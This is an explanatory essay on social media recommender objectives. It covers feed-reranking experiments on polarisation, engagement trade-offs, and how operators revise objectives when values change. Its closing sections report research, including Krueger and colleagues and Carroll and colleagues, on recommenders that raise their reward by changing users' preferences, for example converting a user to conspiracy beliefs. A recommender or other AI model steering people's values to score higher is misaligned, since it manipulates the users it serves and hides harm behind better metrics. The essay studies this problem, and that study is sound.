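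The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* describes two experiments from the summer of 2024. In one, with 727 people, researchers pushed polarising posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group for a week. That group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group and ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In the other, with 529 people, researchers moved extra polarising posts up the feed, and the people who read those feeds became 2.5 degrees cooler towards the other party. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their feeds. People shown fewer polarising posts also felt less angry and sad while reading, but that difference had gone by the final survey.

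Stray and colleagues compare this 2.1-degree change with their own 1.5 degrees and conclude that the finding may be replicating. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards opponents, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant change in feelings towards opponents alone.

During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. This greatly changed how much political content those users saw, but the researchers detected no difference in their polarisation or political attitudes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Related experiments on Meta's platforms limited reshared posts or demoted posts from like-minded sources,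 and also found no effect.

One explanation is that these changes were poorly targeted. Sorting by time or demoting like-minded sources removes some hostile posts, some friendly ones and many that have nothing to do with politics. Piccardi and colleagues moved nearly all the posts they suspected of causing harm, and no others. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge falls in between, because its rankings favoured constructive or balanced posts on desktop computers while participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

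Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, that an algorithm's effects can last after someone switches it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, and when people in this group switched to the ranked feed, their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change their views.

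The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after returning to a chronological feed because they still followed them. If Facebook works similarly, the Meta study may have switched the algorithm off too late to detect its effects. But most of the users who started on X's chronological feed had rejected the default, so they may also have differed from those who started on the ranked feed. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, so this experiment doesn't show that the Meta study missed an effect on it.

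William Brady and colleagues could control the whole ranking because Bluesky lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports that they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of politically extreme users. A summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, also lists a filter that reduced toxic posts and a component that promoted constructive ones. Both require somebody to decide what counts as toxic or constructive, although Brady says in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that the third feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself".

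According to that summary, after the election the engagement feed contained 23% more hostile, moralising or emotional content than the chronological feed. The diversified feed contained 6 to 7% less of this content than the engagement feed. It gave people a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable in political discussion, but it didn't significantly reduce animosity between the parties. This null result deserves some weight because the study was a Registered Report. Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that reviewers assessed the plan before the study began, which makes it harder for researchers to choose their outcomes after seeing the data.

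| Experiment | Platform and length of the change | What changed | Feelings between the parties | Use or enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit; 3 to 4 months by the last survey | More constructive or balanced posts | Slightly less polarised | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X; 7 days | Polarising posts moved down | Warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
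| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky; 8 weeks | Less influence for extreme users | No significant change | Enjoyment kept or improved |
| Meta's 2020 election study | Facebook and Instagram; up to 3 months | Ranked feed to newest first | No detectable change | Less use |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X; 7 weeks | Newest first to ranked feed | No significant change | More use |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X; 7 weeks | Ranked feed to newest first | No significant change | No significant change |

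Experiment length alone doesn't explain the pattern. The shortest experiment found the clearest effect, and its final survey came the day after the new ranking ended, so the effect might have faded within weeks. Readers may also get used to a ranking that stays in place, but a lasting change gives small effects time to accumulate. Nobody has yet compared the same ranking run for a week and for six months.

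### What the new rankings cost in engagement

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is subtitled "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". Participants spent on average about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser the extension monitored. Relative to these averages, the pooled changes in time spent were falls of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a rise of about 11% on X. Total time across the three platforms fell by 11 seconds a day, which could be chance.

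That supports the subtitle if what matters is a person's total time on social media. But no company owns all three platforms, and extra minutes on X don't make up for Meta losing 7% of its users' time. The fall on Facebook is close to the 9% that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when they hid toxic text, so it's probably real. In the paper itself, Stray and colleagues argue more carefully that nobody can assume every platform has already reached the point where doing more good for society must mean doing less business. Their result for X is evidence for this, although they don't know why X differs from Facebook.

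The pooled figures for time spent may cover only the two Perspective rankings instead of all five. The paper's supplement gives almost exactly the same changes for all five rankings together as for the two Perspective rankings alone, on all three platforms, and doesn't explain the match. The five separate effects on X average only about 0.13 minutes a day, well below the pooled 0.32, although a pooled estimate needn't equal a simple average because the rankings started on different dates. The pooled figure also hides the effect of Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

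The separate results are more useful to an operator. Neither of the two rankings that significantly reduced polarisation had a significant effect on combined time. Add News made people's reported experience worse. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did not significantly worsen it, so it is the more promising of the two. Both still reduced time on Facebook by more than 20 seconds a day per person. The extension couldn't monitor phones, so the study would not have detected any participants who disliked the new feed on a laptop and spent more time with the old one on a phone.

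The results of the other experiments are similarly uncertain. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts when they demoted polarising posts. But people whose feeds were changed this way reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third would matter to X if it were real, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was.

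Brady and colleagues found that people with the engagement feed enjoyed Bluesky less overall after the election, while those with the diversified feed enjoyed it as much or more, even though they rated its individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. Brady told MediaCat's *Study* that the supposed trade-off in removing divisive content "may be overstated". He may be right, but advertisers pay for attention, and people can enjoy a platform more while spending less time on it.

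Giving up engagement ranking altogether seems to reduce engagement more than adjusting it does. Chronological feeds reduced use in the Meta study, and switching on X's ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. An operator that wants less hostility would therefore probably lose less engagement by adding a penalty for hostile posts to its existing ranking than by sorting every feed by time.

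### Creators who had no reason to adapt

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand readers, or at most a small part of a platform's audience, so a politician whose angriest posts did well before the experiment would have seen them do just as well during it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a 2024 guide by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, says the browser-extension method can't capture wider effects because it can't change the experience of whole groups of connected users together. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Meta study.

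Stray and colleagues expect a platform that adopted one of their rankings to see larger benefits. It could change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who became less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and journalists and politicians might write more constructively once constructive posts reached more readers. Creators have adapted to ranking changes before, as when Facebook's points system for "meaningful social interactions" led political parties to post more attacks.

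The same precedent suggests that the benefits could shrink. Perspective scores posts higher for personal stories and expressions of compassion, so a publisher that knew this could open its attacks on opponents with moving anecdotes to rank higher. Nobody had a reason to do this during the experiment, so the classifiers scored only posts written for other purposes. Only a change to a whole platform could show which of the two effects would be larger.

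A browser extension also has to work mostly with posts the platform has selected. Add News, Diverse Approval and Challenging Stereotypes brought in posts from elsewhere, but only from sources their designers had listed.

### Who chose these values

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the feed should favour or what to measure. Academic judges picked the winning entries in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and the organisers picked the rest. Participants agreed to "small changes" in their feeds in exchange for payment, but they didn't know which ranking they had. They ended up feeling slightly cooler towards their own party, and nobody had asked whether they wanted their feelings about either party to change.

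Some of the choices are easy to dispute. Piccardi and colleagues counted opposition to bipartisanship among their eight harmful attitudes, but someone who believes a compromise would betray a minority's rights has a principled reason to oppose it. They reduced the risk of penalizing such a view by demoting only posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. They deleted no posts, and a co-author, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that they had been cautious because of concerns about censorship. Challenging Stereotypes left out strongly partisan posts at both ends of the spectrum, which treats moderation as a virtue. A campaigner with an unpopular but correct view would struggle to reach people in such a feed.

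Reducing affective polarisation is a contested aim. Stray and colleagues argue that hostility between parties weakens trust and democratic norms and can lead to violence, though they acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence linking it to violence or undemocratic attitudes. They say they want to make conflict more constructive, not remove it. Someone who thinks the other party is dangerous might reply that feeling warmer towards it would be a mistake.

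These experiments show that a feed can rank posts for compassion, balance or civility, and that doing so can slightly change how readers feel. They can't show that those are the right values to rank for, since Piccardi and colleagues could increase the hostility in a feed as easily as they could reduce it.

According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind or create their own. Users would then choose the values themselves, but those who pick a less hostile feed may well already be the least hostile.

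## How should the objective be revised when values change?

An operator that chose a good objective would still have to revise it later. In their 2024 synthesis, Stray and colleagues point out that values, and people's understanding of them, keep changing, and that an individual's values often change faster than a society's. For example, a listener can tire of a band in a week, while a society's attitude to an ethnic joke may take decades to shift.

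### Four kinds of change

"Values have changed" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different revision.

| What changes | Example | What the operator has to revise |
|---|---|---|
| A person's tastes | A listener moves from metal to jazz | The predictions about that listener |
| A person's considered values | A viewer decides to give up gambling videos but still clicks on them | How much clicks count against what the viewer says they want |
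| A society's standards | A joke that most people accepted comes to seem demeaning | The definitions and labels that classifiers learn from |
| The operator's understanding of a proxy | Facebook's data scientists find that comments often come from quarrels | The predictions or weights in the formula |

Retraining on recent behaviour handles a change of taste. If the listener plays more jazz, the retrained model predicts more jazz, and the formula can stay the same. Retraining can miss other kinds of change. The viewer still clicks on gambling videos, so a retrained model keeps predicting those clicks and the feed keeps offering the videos. People whom the joke doesn't target may keep liking it, so the number of likes hardly changes. If Facebook had only retrained its models on the latest comments, they would have become better at finding posts that start quarrels.

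An operator can't tell from behaviour alone what kind of change has occurred. Someone who stops clicking on political news may be bored with it or may have decided to read less of it, or the recommender may have changed what they want.

Measures of "preference drift" can also miss a change in what someone wants when their behavior stays the same. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift in Amazon reviews by how much the mix of product categories differs between periods, how much a person's average rating varies, and what fraction of items is new to them. A similar measure of category mix would show no change for the viewer who wants to give up gambling videos but hasn't managed to.

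### How quickly should an estimate follow new behaviour?

Even for tastes, the operator has to choose how fast to react. A simple way to track an interest is a running estimate, which moves part of the way towards each new observation:

New estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × new observation

Here a is the weight on the new observation. After a sudden change, each update multiplies the gap between the estimate and the truth by (1 − a), so n updates multiply it by (1 − a)ⁿ. The gap halves after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − a) updates.

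A larger weight a also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise, such as an accidental click or an evening when a friend borrowed the phone. Suppose these errors are independent, and let V be the variance (spread) of the estimate divided by the variance of a single observation. Each update multiplies the old error by (1 − a) and adds a new error multiplied by a. Once V stops changing, V = (1 − a)²V + a², which gives V = a/(2 − a).

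| Weight on each new observation | Updates to close half the gap | Share of noise variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |

*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. If the system updates its estimate of the reader's interest daily, giving each new day a weight of 0.1, the estimate reaches 77% of full interest by the end of the two weeks and is still at 37% a week later. With a weight of 0.5, it falls below 1% in that week. But a single evening's curiosity would move the estimate halfway to full interest with a weight of 0.5, and only a tenth of the way with a weight of 0.1.

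No single speed of revision is likely to suit every user. The method in *MEMOIR* ranked items better than its rivals only for the users whose preferences drifted most or least. For the half of users in between, an existing method did better. *MEMOIR* hypothesizes that this is because these users' preferences go back and forth, whereas the new method assumes that preferences keep moving in one direction.

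An operator could instead update only the users who have changed. *PEARL* (2026) tests a method for selectively forgetting old data when only some people's preferences shift. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, an item's score for such a user would fall from 4.5 to 3.5, then 2.5, then 1.5. Every method tested did sharply worse until the third round. Trying out unfamiliar items during the change produced information that helped once preferences had settled. Real people seldom reverse all their tastes at once, so the simulation is better for comparing methods than for predicting how much worse a real service would do.

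The operator can also distinguish between kinds of interest. *ClawRec* (2026) includes a scoring guide for descriptions of a user's interests. A description scores well if it separates current needs from cooling, expired or user-suppressed interests and from finished one-off tasks. For example, someone who has just bought a washing machine has finished a task, even if they looked at many washing machines last week.

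### Asking people again

Faster updating doesn't help the viewer who wants to stop watching gambling videos, because the recommendations would only follow each relapse more quickly. The direct way to learn that people's values have changed is to ask them. Some of the Pittsburgh food charity's participants retrained their models by answering more questions. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook may now ask people who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about it.

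POPROX, a news recommender that researchers run for experiments, surveys its readers on a repeating cycle. In the fifth week of each cycle, it asks about personal characteristics and demographics, which rotate from one cycle to the next. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the team wants more of its active readers to respond and is looking into whether it needs to reward people for completing surveys. The team also knows of little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people's experience or how long the effect lasts, so it is unclear how often to survey readers.

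Users tire of frequent surveys, which limits what a service can use the answers for. If it surveys a random tenth of its users each month, it asks each person about once a year and still gets a monthly average. That average can show that a weight in the formula used for everyone needs changing, but each person's answers come too rarely to keep their own feed up to date.

The timing of the question matters too. Stray and colleagues (2021) suggest showing people a summary of what the system recommended and how they used it over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how happy they are with it or how well it matches their goals. They say versions of this "regret test" have had some use in the technology industry, though they don't name a company.

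Research on regret suggests that such questions would pick up something that usage data misses. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a study by Lukoff and colleagues of 86,402 sessions of app use. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful or problematic a session felt, but the session's length did not. The paper also cites research by Cho and colleagues, in which people rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling a feed or following recommendations. Most of the sessions they regretted had started with a meaningful aim and drifted into mindless use. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), which analyzed 34,313 screenshots from 664 sessions on five social media apps, also found that regret varied with what people were doing.

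A monthly answer, however, covers hundreds of posts and doesn't identify which ones influenced it. A running estimate that gives each new answer a weight of 0.1 would also take more than half a year to close half the gap between it and the new answers. A weight of 0.5 would shorten that to a month, but one bad week could then swing the estimate. Operators would probably learn more by giving randomly chosen groups different objectives and comparing the groups' average answers.

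### What return visits can reveal

Since few people answer surveys, some researchers look for lasting preferences in when people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the distinction Kleinberg and his co-authors drew between an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. They assume that a moreish session tempts people back soon and then loses its pull, while a useful session goes on bringing them back for longer. Each past visit therefore adds two terms to the rate at which a person visits:

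Visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

- **μ** is how often the person would visit anyway.
- **s** is the time since the past visit.
- **a₁** and **a₂** are the numbers of further visits that the session is expected to trigger through impulse and through usefulness.
- **b₁** and **b₂** are how fast the two effects fade, with b₁ larger than b₂.

The table uses the researchers' fading rates, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1. The sessions are invented, and time is measured in days for illustration.

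| Session | a₁ (impulse) | a₂ (usefulness) | Added visit rate straight after | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clips | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Skiing lessons | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A moreish session and a useful one are each expected to trigger half a visit in total, so an operator has to use the timing of return visits, rather than their number, to tell the two apart. From many visits, the method learns two sets of numbers for each person, one for what is moreish to them and one for what is useful, and ranks items by usefulness alone.

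Agarwal and colleagues prove that a record of visits is enough to separate the two effects if the effects fade at different rates, the person has seen a wide enough variety of items, and what appears in a session does not depend on when the person visited before. The last condition is hard to guarantee in a feed that adapts after every visit.

They tested the method only on simulated data that fitted their assumptions, where its recommendations were much more useful than those from engagement ranking. Each sample in the simulation contained 1,000 sessions. A person who opened an app five times a day would need more than six months to produce that many, and their values might change in the meantime. The researchers suggest pooling the records of similar users, which would be faster but would miss a change in just one user's values.

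A bigger problem is that the method identifies value by how long its effect lasts. The researchers say they don't model long-term addiction. If someone has gambled every Friday for years, the method could misclassify that habit as a lasting preference.

Newer work has used return visits on real services, though mostly to increase retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports better long-term retention in an online experiment with 24 million users. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) counts the days on which a podcast listener returns to a show during the 59 days after discovering it. Returning to one show is easier to trace to a recommendation than returning to the whole app. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that returns are sparse, arrive late and are only partly caused by any one recommendation. In its data, about 4%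 of people who rarely used the service became regular users. Several simple engagement signals seemed to predict this change, but the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for the number of items people had seen.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses ratings instead of returns. It gives each item an "enrichment" value for what the user truly wants from it and a "temptation" value for its immediate appeal. In its model, people choose by a weighted mixture of the two. In an invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6.

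| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Good drama | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Reality show | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the service offers only the documentary, the person scrolls instead and gets 1 unit of enrichment. If it offers the drama, they watch it and get 6. The right recommendation also depends on what else the person could be doing. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is 4.6. All three programmes score higher, so the person would watch any of them instead of revising, and the service does best by recommending nothing.

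To estimate the two values, Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one, so a change in someone's ratings could reveal a change in what they value before their choices do. The method beat alternatives that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens film data. The researchers think it suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

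### Resets, expiry and instructions

Users can also ask the system to disregard their past interactions. According to Trattner, Instagram offers a reset, after which it begins personalising again from later interactions. Users can keep the accounts they follow. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending that resets be complete and permanent and that users' feedback have quick and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but regulators draw on them when assessing compliance with EU law.

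A reset clears the old evidence without changing the objective. If the viewer of gambling videos resets their feed and then clicks on another gambling video, the system starts learning to recommend such videos again. A reset also erases useful preferences, not just unwanted ones.

Old information can expire gradually or after a set period. In a running estimate, it fades gradually because each update shrinks the influence of everything before it. Threads uses a set period for its "Dear Algo" requests, which last three days. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, has said that this limit may change once the team works out the ideal length. He added that if people engage with many of the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them (Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*), so a temporary request can have a lasting effect. When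 the feature launched, Meta didn't explain how it weighs requests against other signals or what happens when they expire, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

An instruction is harder to handle when it conflicts with what the user does next. Suppose a user asks to stop seeing disaster videos, and the platform sets its estimate of their interest to zero but keeps updating it from their behaviour. If they behave as before, the estimate returns halfway to its old value in seven updates when each new observation has a weight of 0.1, and in one update when the weight is 0.5. A system that adapts faster to new tastes therefore also overrides the request sooner. To avoid this, the platform has to store the instruction separately from the estimate.

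Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, even if they read a related article. A softer request to "show less" can adapt to behaviour, as long as the platform makes that clear. Pausing recommended disaster videos shouldn't hide a local newspaper the user follows or stop them searching for its coverage. The platform should also explain what it will recommend instead. Outsiders could test these promises by checking whether an excluded topic returns early, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline.

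The argument against Trattner's rule is that instructions also become outdated. Someone who blocks posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage may want to see them two years later but have forgotten the setting. Giving instructions an end date solves much of this problem, and a platform could ask the person whether to renew them. It shouldn't ask just after the person has clicked on something they meant to avoid, because they are most likely to give in then and let the block expire.

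For a fixed period, then, there is a stronger case for following a user's instruction than their clicks. People click for many reasons, including fear, habit and a wish to check whether something is true, but when they give an instruction they at least state what they want. Without reliable instructions, users can influence the system only by ignoring things that tempt them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models how much foresight this takes for a person who decides carefully whether to open an item but can't control how long they stay.

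### When a definition or a proxy changes

Personal settings can't correct a definition that everyone shares. If society's idea of a demeaning joke changes, the operator has to relabel the examples its classifier learned from. Adding some new labels may not be enough. Suppose a training set has 90,000 old ratings of such jokes, all "acceptable", and the operator adds 10,000 new ones, all "toxic". A classifier that predicts the fraction of raters who would call a joke toxic will give these jokes a score near 0.1. That is below the 0.3 cut-off that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used, so the classifier would still let them through. The operator needs to drop the old ratings or collect new ones for the same jokes.

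Stray and colleagues report that large companies normally use "evolving" sets of labelled examples, with labels from paid workers, users' spam reports or survey answers. But in none of their cases did a company relabel old examples because a definition had changed. Relabelling is expensive because a new definition could make many of the ratings behind a classifier obsolete.

A new definition also makes old and new statistics hard to compare. If measured toxicity rises from 3% to 5% after relabelling, the posts may have got worse or the classifier may be stricter. The operator can find out by running both classifiers on last year's posts. If the new one also flags 5% of those, the feed hasn't become more toxic.

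An operator can test whether a new formula works better than the old one by leaving a random group of users on the old one for months. Suppose the share of users who regret their month on the service falls from 30% to 24% among those on the new formula, and from 30% to 26% among those still on the old one. The change then accounts for only two of the six points. El Malki and colleagues mention that Twitter had a group of this kind, which it kept on a chronological feed for a long time.

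Even this comparison becomes less reliable with time. Creators adapt to the formula that most users have, so the old formula soon ranks posts written for the new one. The comparison group shows what the old formula would do now, but not what the service would have been like if the formula had never changed. The operator also has to justify leaving people for months with a feed it believes is worse.

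### Creators and unannounced changes

Creators need some predictability. A small studio that spends three months on a long documentary can lose its audience if the platform starts to favour short clips the week before release. Large publishers can spread that risk over many formats and pay people to watch for changes, so frequent revisions probably favour them. An operator could announce a change in advance and phase it in, though this also gives people time to find ways to exploit the new weights. However, a rule that protects people from harm may have to take effect at once.

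Platforms make many changes to their recommender systems without notice. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the models and signals behind the recommendations change frequently. Without notice, a creator whose audience halves can't tell whether people lost interest or the ranking changed, and a researcher who compares feeds in March and June may attribute a difference to an election when a new ranking weight caused it.

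A dated log of changes to the objective, giving the reason for each and who approved it, would help both of them. It should list changes to weights, labels and definitions, including those that X now reveals only after the fact, in occasional code updates. It needn't list every retraining, since updating a model only to reflect people's current tastes doesn't change its objective.

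## What if the recommender changes the values it follows?

Operators can retrain their models, survey their users or track return visits to keep up with what people want. But the recommender chooses what people see, which can alter what they want. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe how a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

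Individual users can develop new interests. For instance, people tend to find a fake news story more credible once they have seen it, so they may click on more like it. The audience can also change because some people leave. If inflammatory posts drive away moderate readers and the rest are easier to predict, the system becomes more accurate without serving anyone better. In both cases, the operator would record an improvement.

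### A three-period example

Suppose a service recommends one item in each of three periods and scores it by how much the user likes it at the time. Ordinary content scores 0.5 each time, for a total of 1.5. Videos of furious arguments score only 0.4 at first, but watching one changes the user's taste, so they score 0.9 in each of the next two periods, for a total of 2.2.

A system that looks one step ahead starts with ordinary content, which earns 0.5 against 0.4 for the arguments. The user's taste then doesn't change, so the system makes the same choice in every period. A system that plans for all three periods picks the arguments. Nobody has to program it to change people's tastes, because changing them leads to the highest total. Over H periods the arguments earn 0.4H − 0.5 more than ordinary content, so planning for two periods is enough to favour them.

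Whether the user is better off depends on which taste does the scoring. Suppose that the changed user would give ordinary content only 0.3.

| Taste that scores all three periods | Ordinary content | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at each moment | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| The original taste | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The changed taste | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The user would rather have avoided the arguments before their values changed, but is now glad of them. More engagement data can't settle the disagreement, because the user's reports of their tastes are correct both before and after the change.

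### Which self should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. In the usual model of a system that makes a series of decisions, a fixed reward function scores each step and the system maximises the total. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, so the total becomes:

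Total reward = sum over all steps t of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The designer has to decide which of the person's possible states of mind to use when scoring each action the system takes in a given situation. If no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, mathematics can't settle that choice.

A recommender that maximises clicks over time scores each recommendation by the user's state of mind at that moment. In one of the paper's examples, Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If the system plans for three periods or more, its highest-scoring plan is always to convert him.

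**The final self.** People often understand an experience better in hindsight, which is a reason to let them judge it at the end. But this standard gives no weight to Bob's original objection, so the system is rewarded for converting him even if it plans for only a single period. The monthly regret surveys described in the previous section have the same weakness, because anyone whose values the feed changed during the month will answer according to their new values.

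**The initial self.** A system that counts only a person's original preferences can keep those preferences from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him believing and draw him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he will probably repeat what he said before. This standard can also push people away from their original state of mind, even though the system would seem to have nothing to gain by changing their tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served only his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

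Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should act only in ways that the user would rate at least as highly as having no system, in every state of mind they could reach. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another. If ordinary content stands for having no system in the three-period example, this rule excludes the arguments, because they score 1.2 under the user's original taste and ordinary content scores 1.5. But the rule can also exclude nearly everything else. In Bob's case, the values he would hold as a believer can rule out an action even if the system never converts him, and the only acceptable course is to do nothing.

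The same numbers can apply to a change that many people would welcome. Suppose the system instead introduces Bob to opera, which he can't stand at first but later loves. The best plan under each standard stays the same, but far fewer people would object to it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may not be able to identify the right standard from a problem's formal structure, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about the influence.

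### What simulations show

An operator could try to predict how a new recommender would change people before launching it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this using records of what users were shown and what they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from that history, and the designers assume a formula for converting those preferences into the probability of each choice. The software picks a choice using these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats, so it can simulate how users would respond to weeks with a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

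The method then penalises unwanted shifts. It scores the chosen items on engagement, on how much the user would have valued them with their initial tastes, and on how much the user would have valued them with the tastes they would have developed if items had been recommended at random. Carroll and colleagues call the change in taste under random recommendations "natural" and treat it as relatively safe. They weighted the three scores equally and tested the method on simulated users, whose real preferences they could observe.

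| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial taste | Value by "natural" taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-range | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-range, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-range system without a penalty had the highest engagement, but it narrowed users' tastes and chose items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but the penalty reduced the long-range system's engagement by 30%. The penalised system's engagement was only about 8% below the ordinary one-step system's, which is the fairer comparison for a company that doesn't yet plan ahead.

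Equal weights wouldn't always be enough. In the three-period example, if the user's taste would have stayed the same without the recommender, the arguments score 2.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 4.6 and ordinary content scores 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the system would still change the user. If the weight on each of the last two parts is raised to 1.5, ordinary content scores 6.0 and the arguments score 5.8. If the system planned for ten periods, each of those weights would have to be above 1.75. So the penalty is another weight that has to be set by hand, and a system that plans further ahead may need a larger one.

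These results show that the problem is possible, but give little evidence of how common it is. Carroll and colleagues made their simulated users more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by steering users towards those tastes. They acknowledge that real services may not offer the same gain, and that real users' tastes probably change in more complicated ways.

*SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate 50 users browsing a film service that recommended only action and horror. The simulated users tended to rate those two genres higher as they scrolled, particularly after 20 pages. This resembles the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. But a language model may reproduce the effect because it was trained on text about people, in which case the result wouldn't show how strongly a real feed changes them.

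### What happened to real users

Field experiments study real users rather than simulated ones. However, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that these experiments usually observe people for a short time and depend on what platforms allow.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose further videos from sets of four. For some participants, three of the four options usually took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others had two options from each side. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.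 In the fourth experiment, increasingly extreme videos had little effect either. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so an effect that builds up over months, or one on a small group of susceptible people, could still exist.

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied a much larger change. An Indian video platform replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the usual ranking. After a month, the first group had seen 27% fewer toxic posts, Kalra's term for abusive political posts about Muslims, but they were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. A survey found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that behaviour depends mainly on people's existing tastes.

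That conclusion may be too strong. The experiment removed an algorithm from people who had already used it, and a month may not be long enough to undo tastes formed over years. Kalra also estimates that 1% less exposure to toxic posts leads to only 0.16% less sharing, but the estimate comes from a model that assumes people's underlying tastes are fixed.

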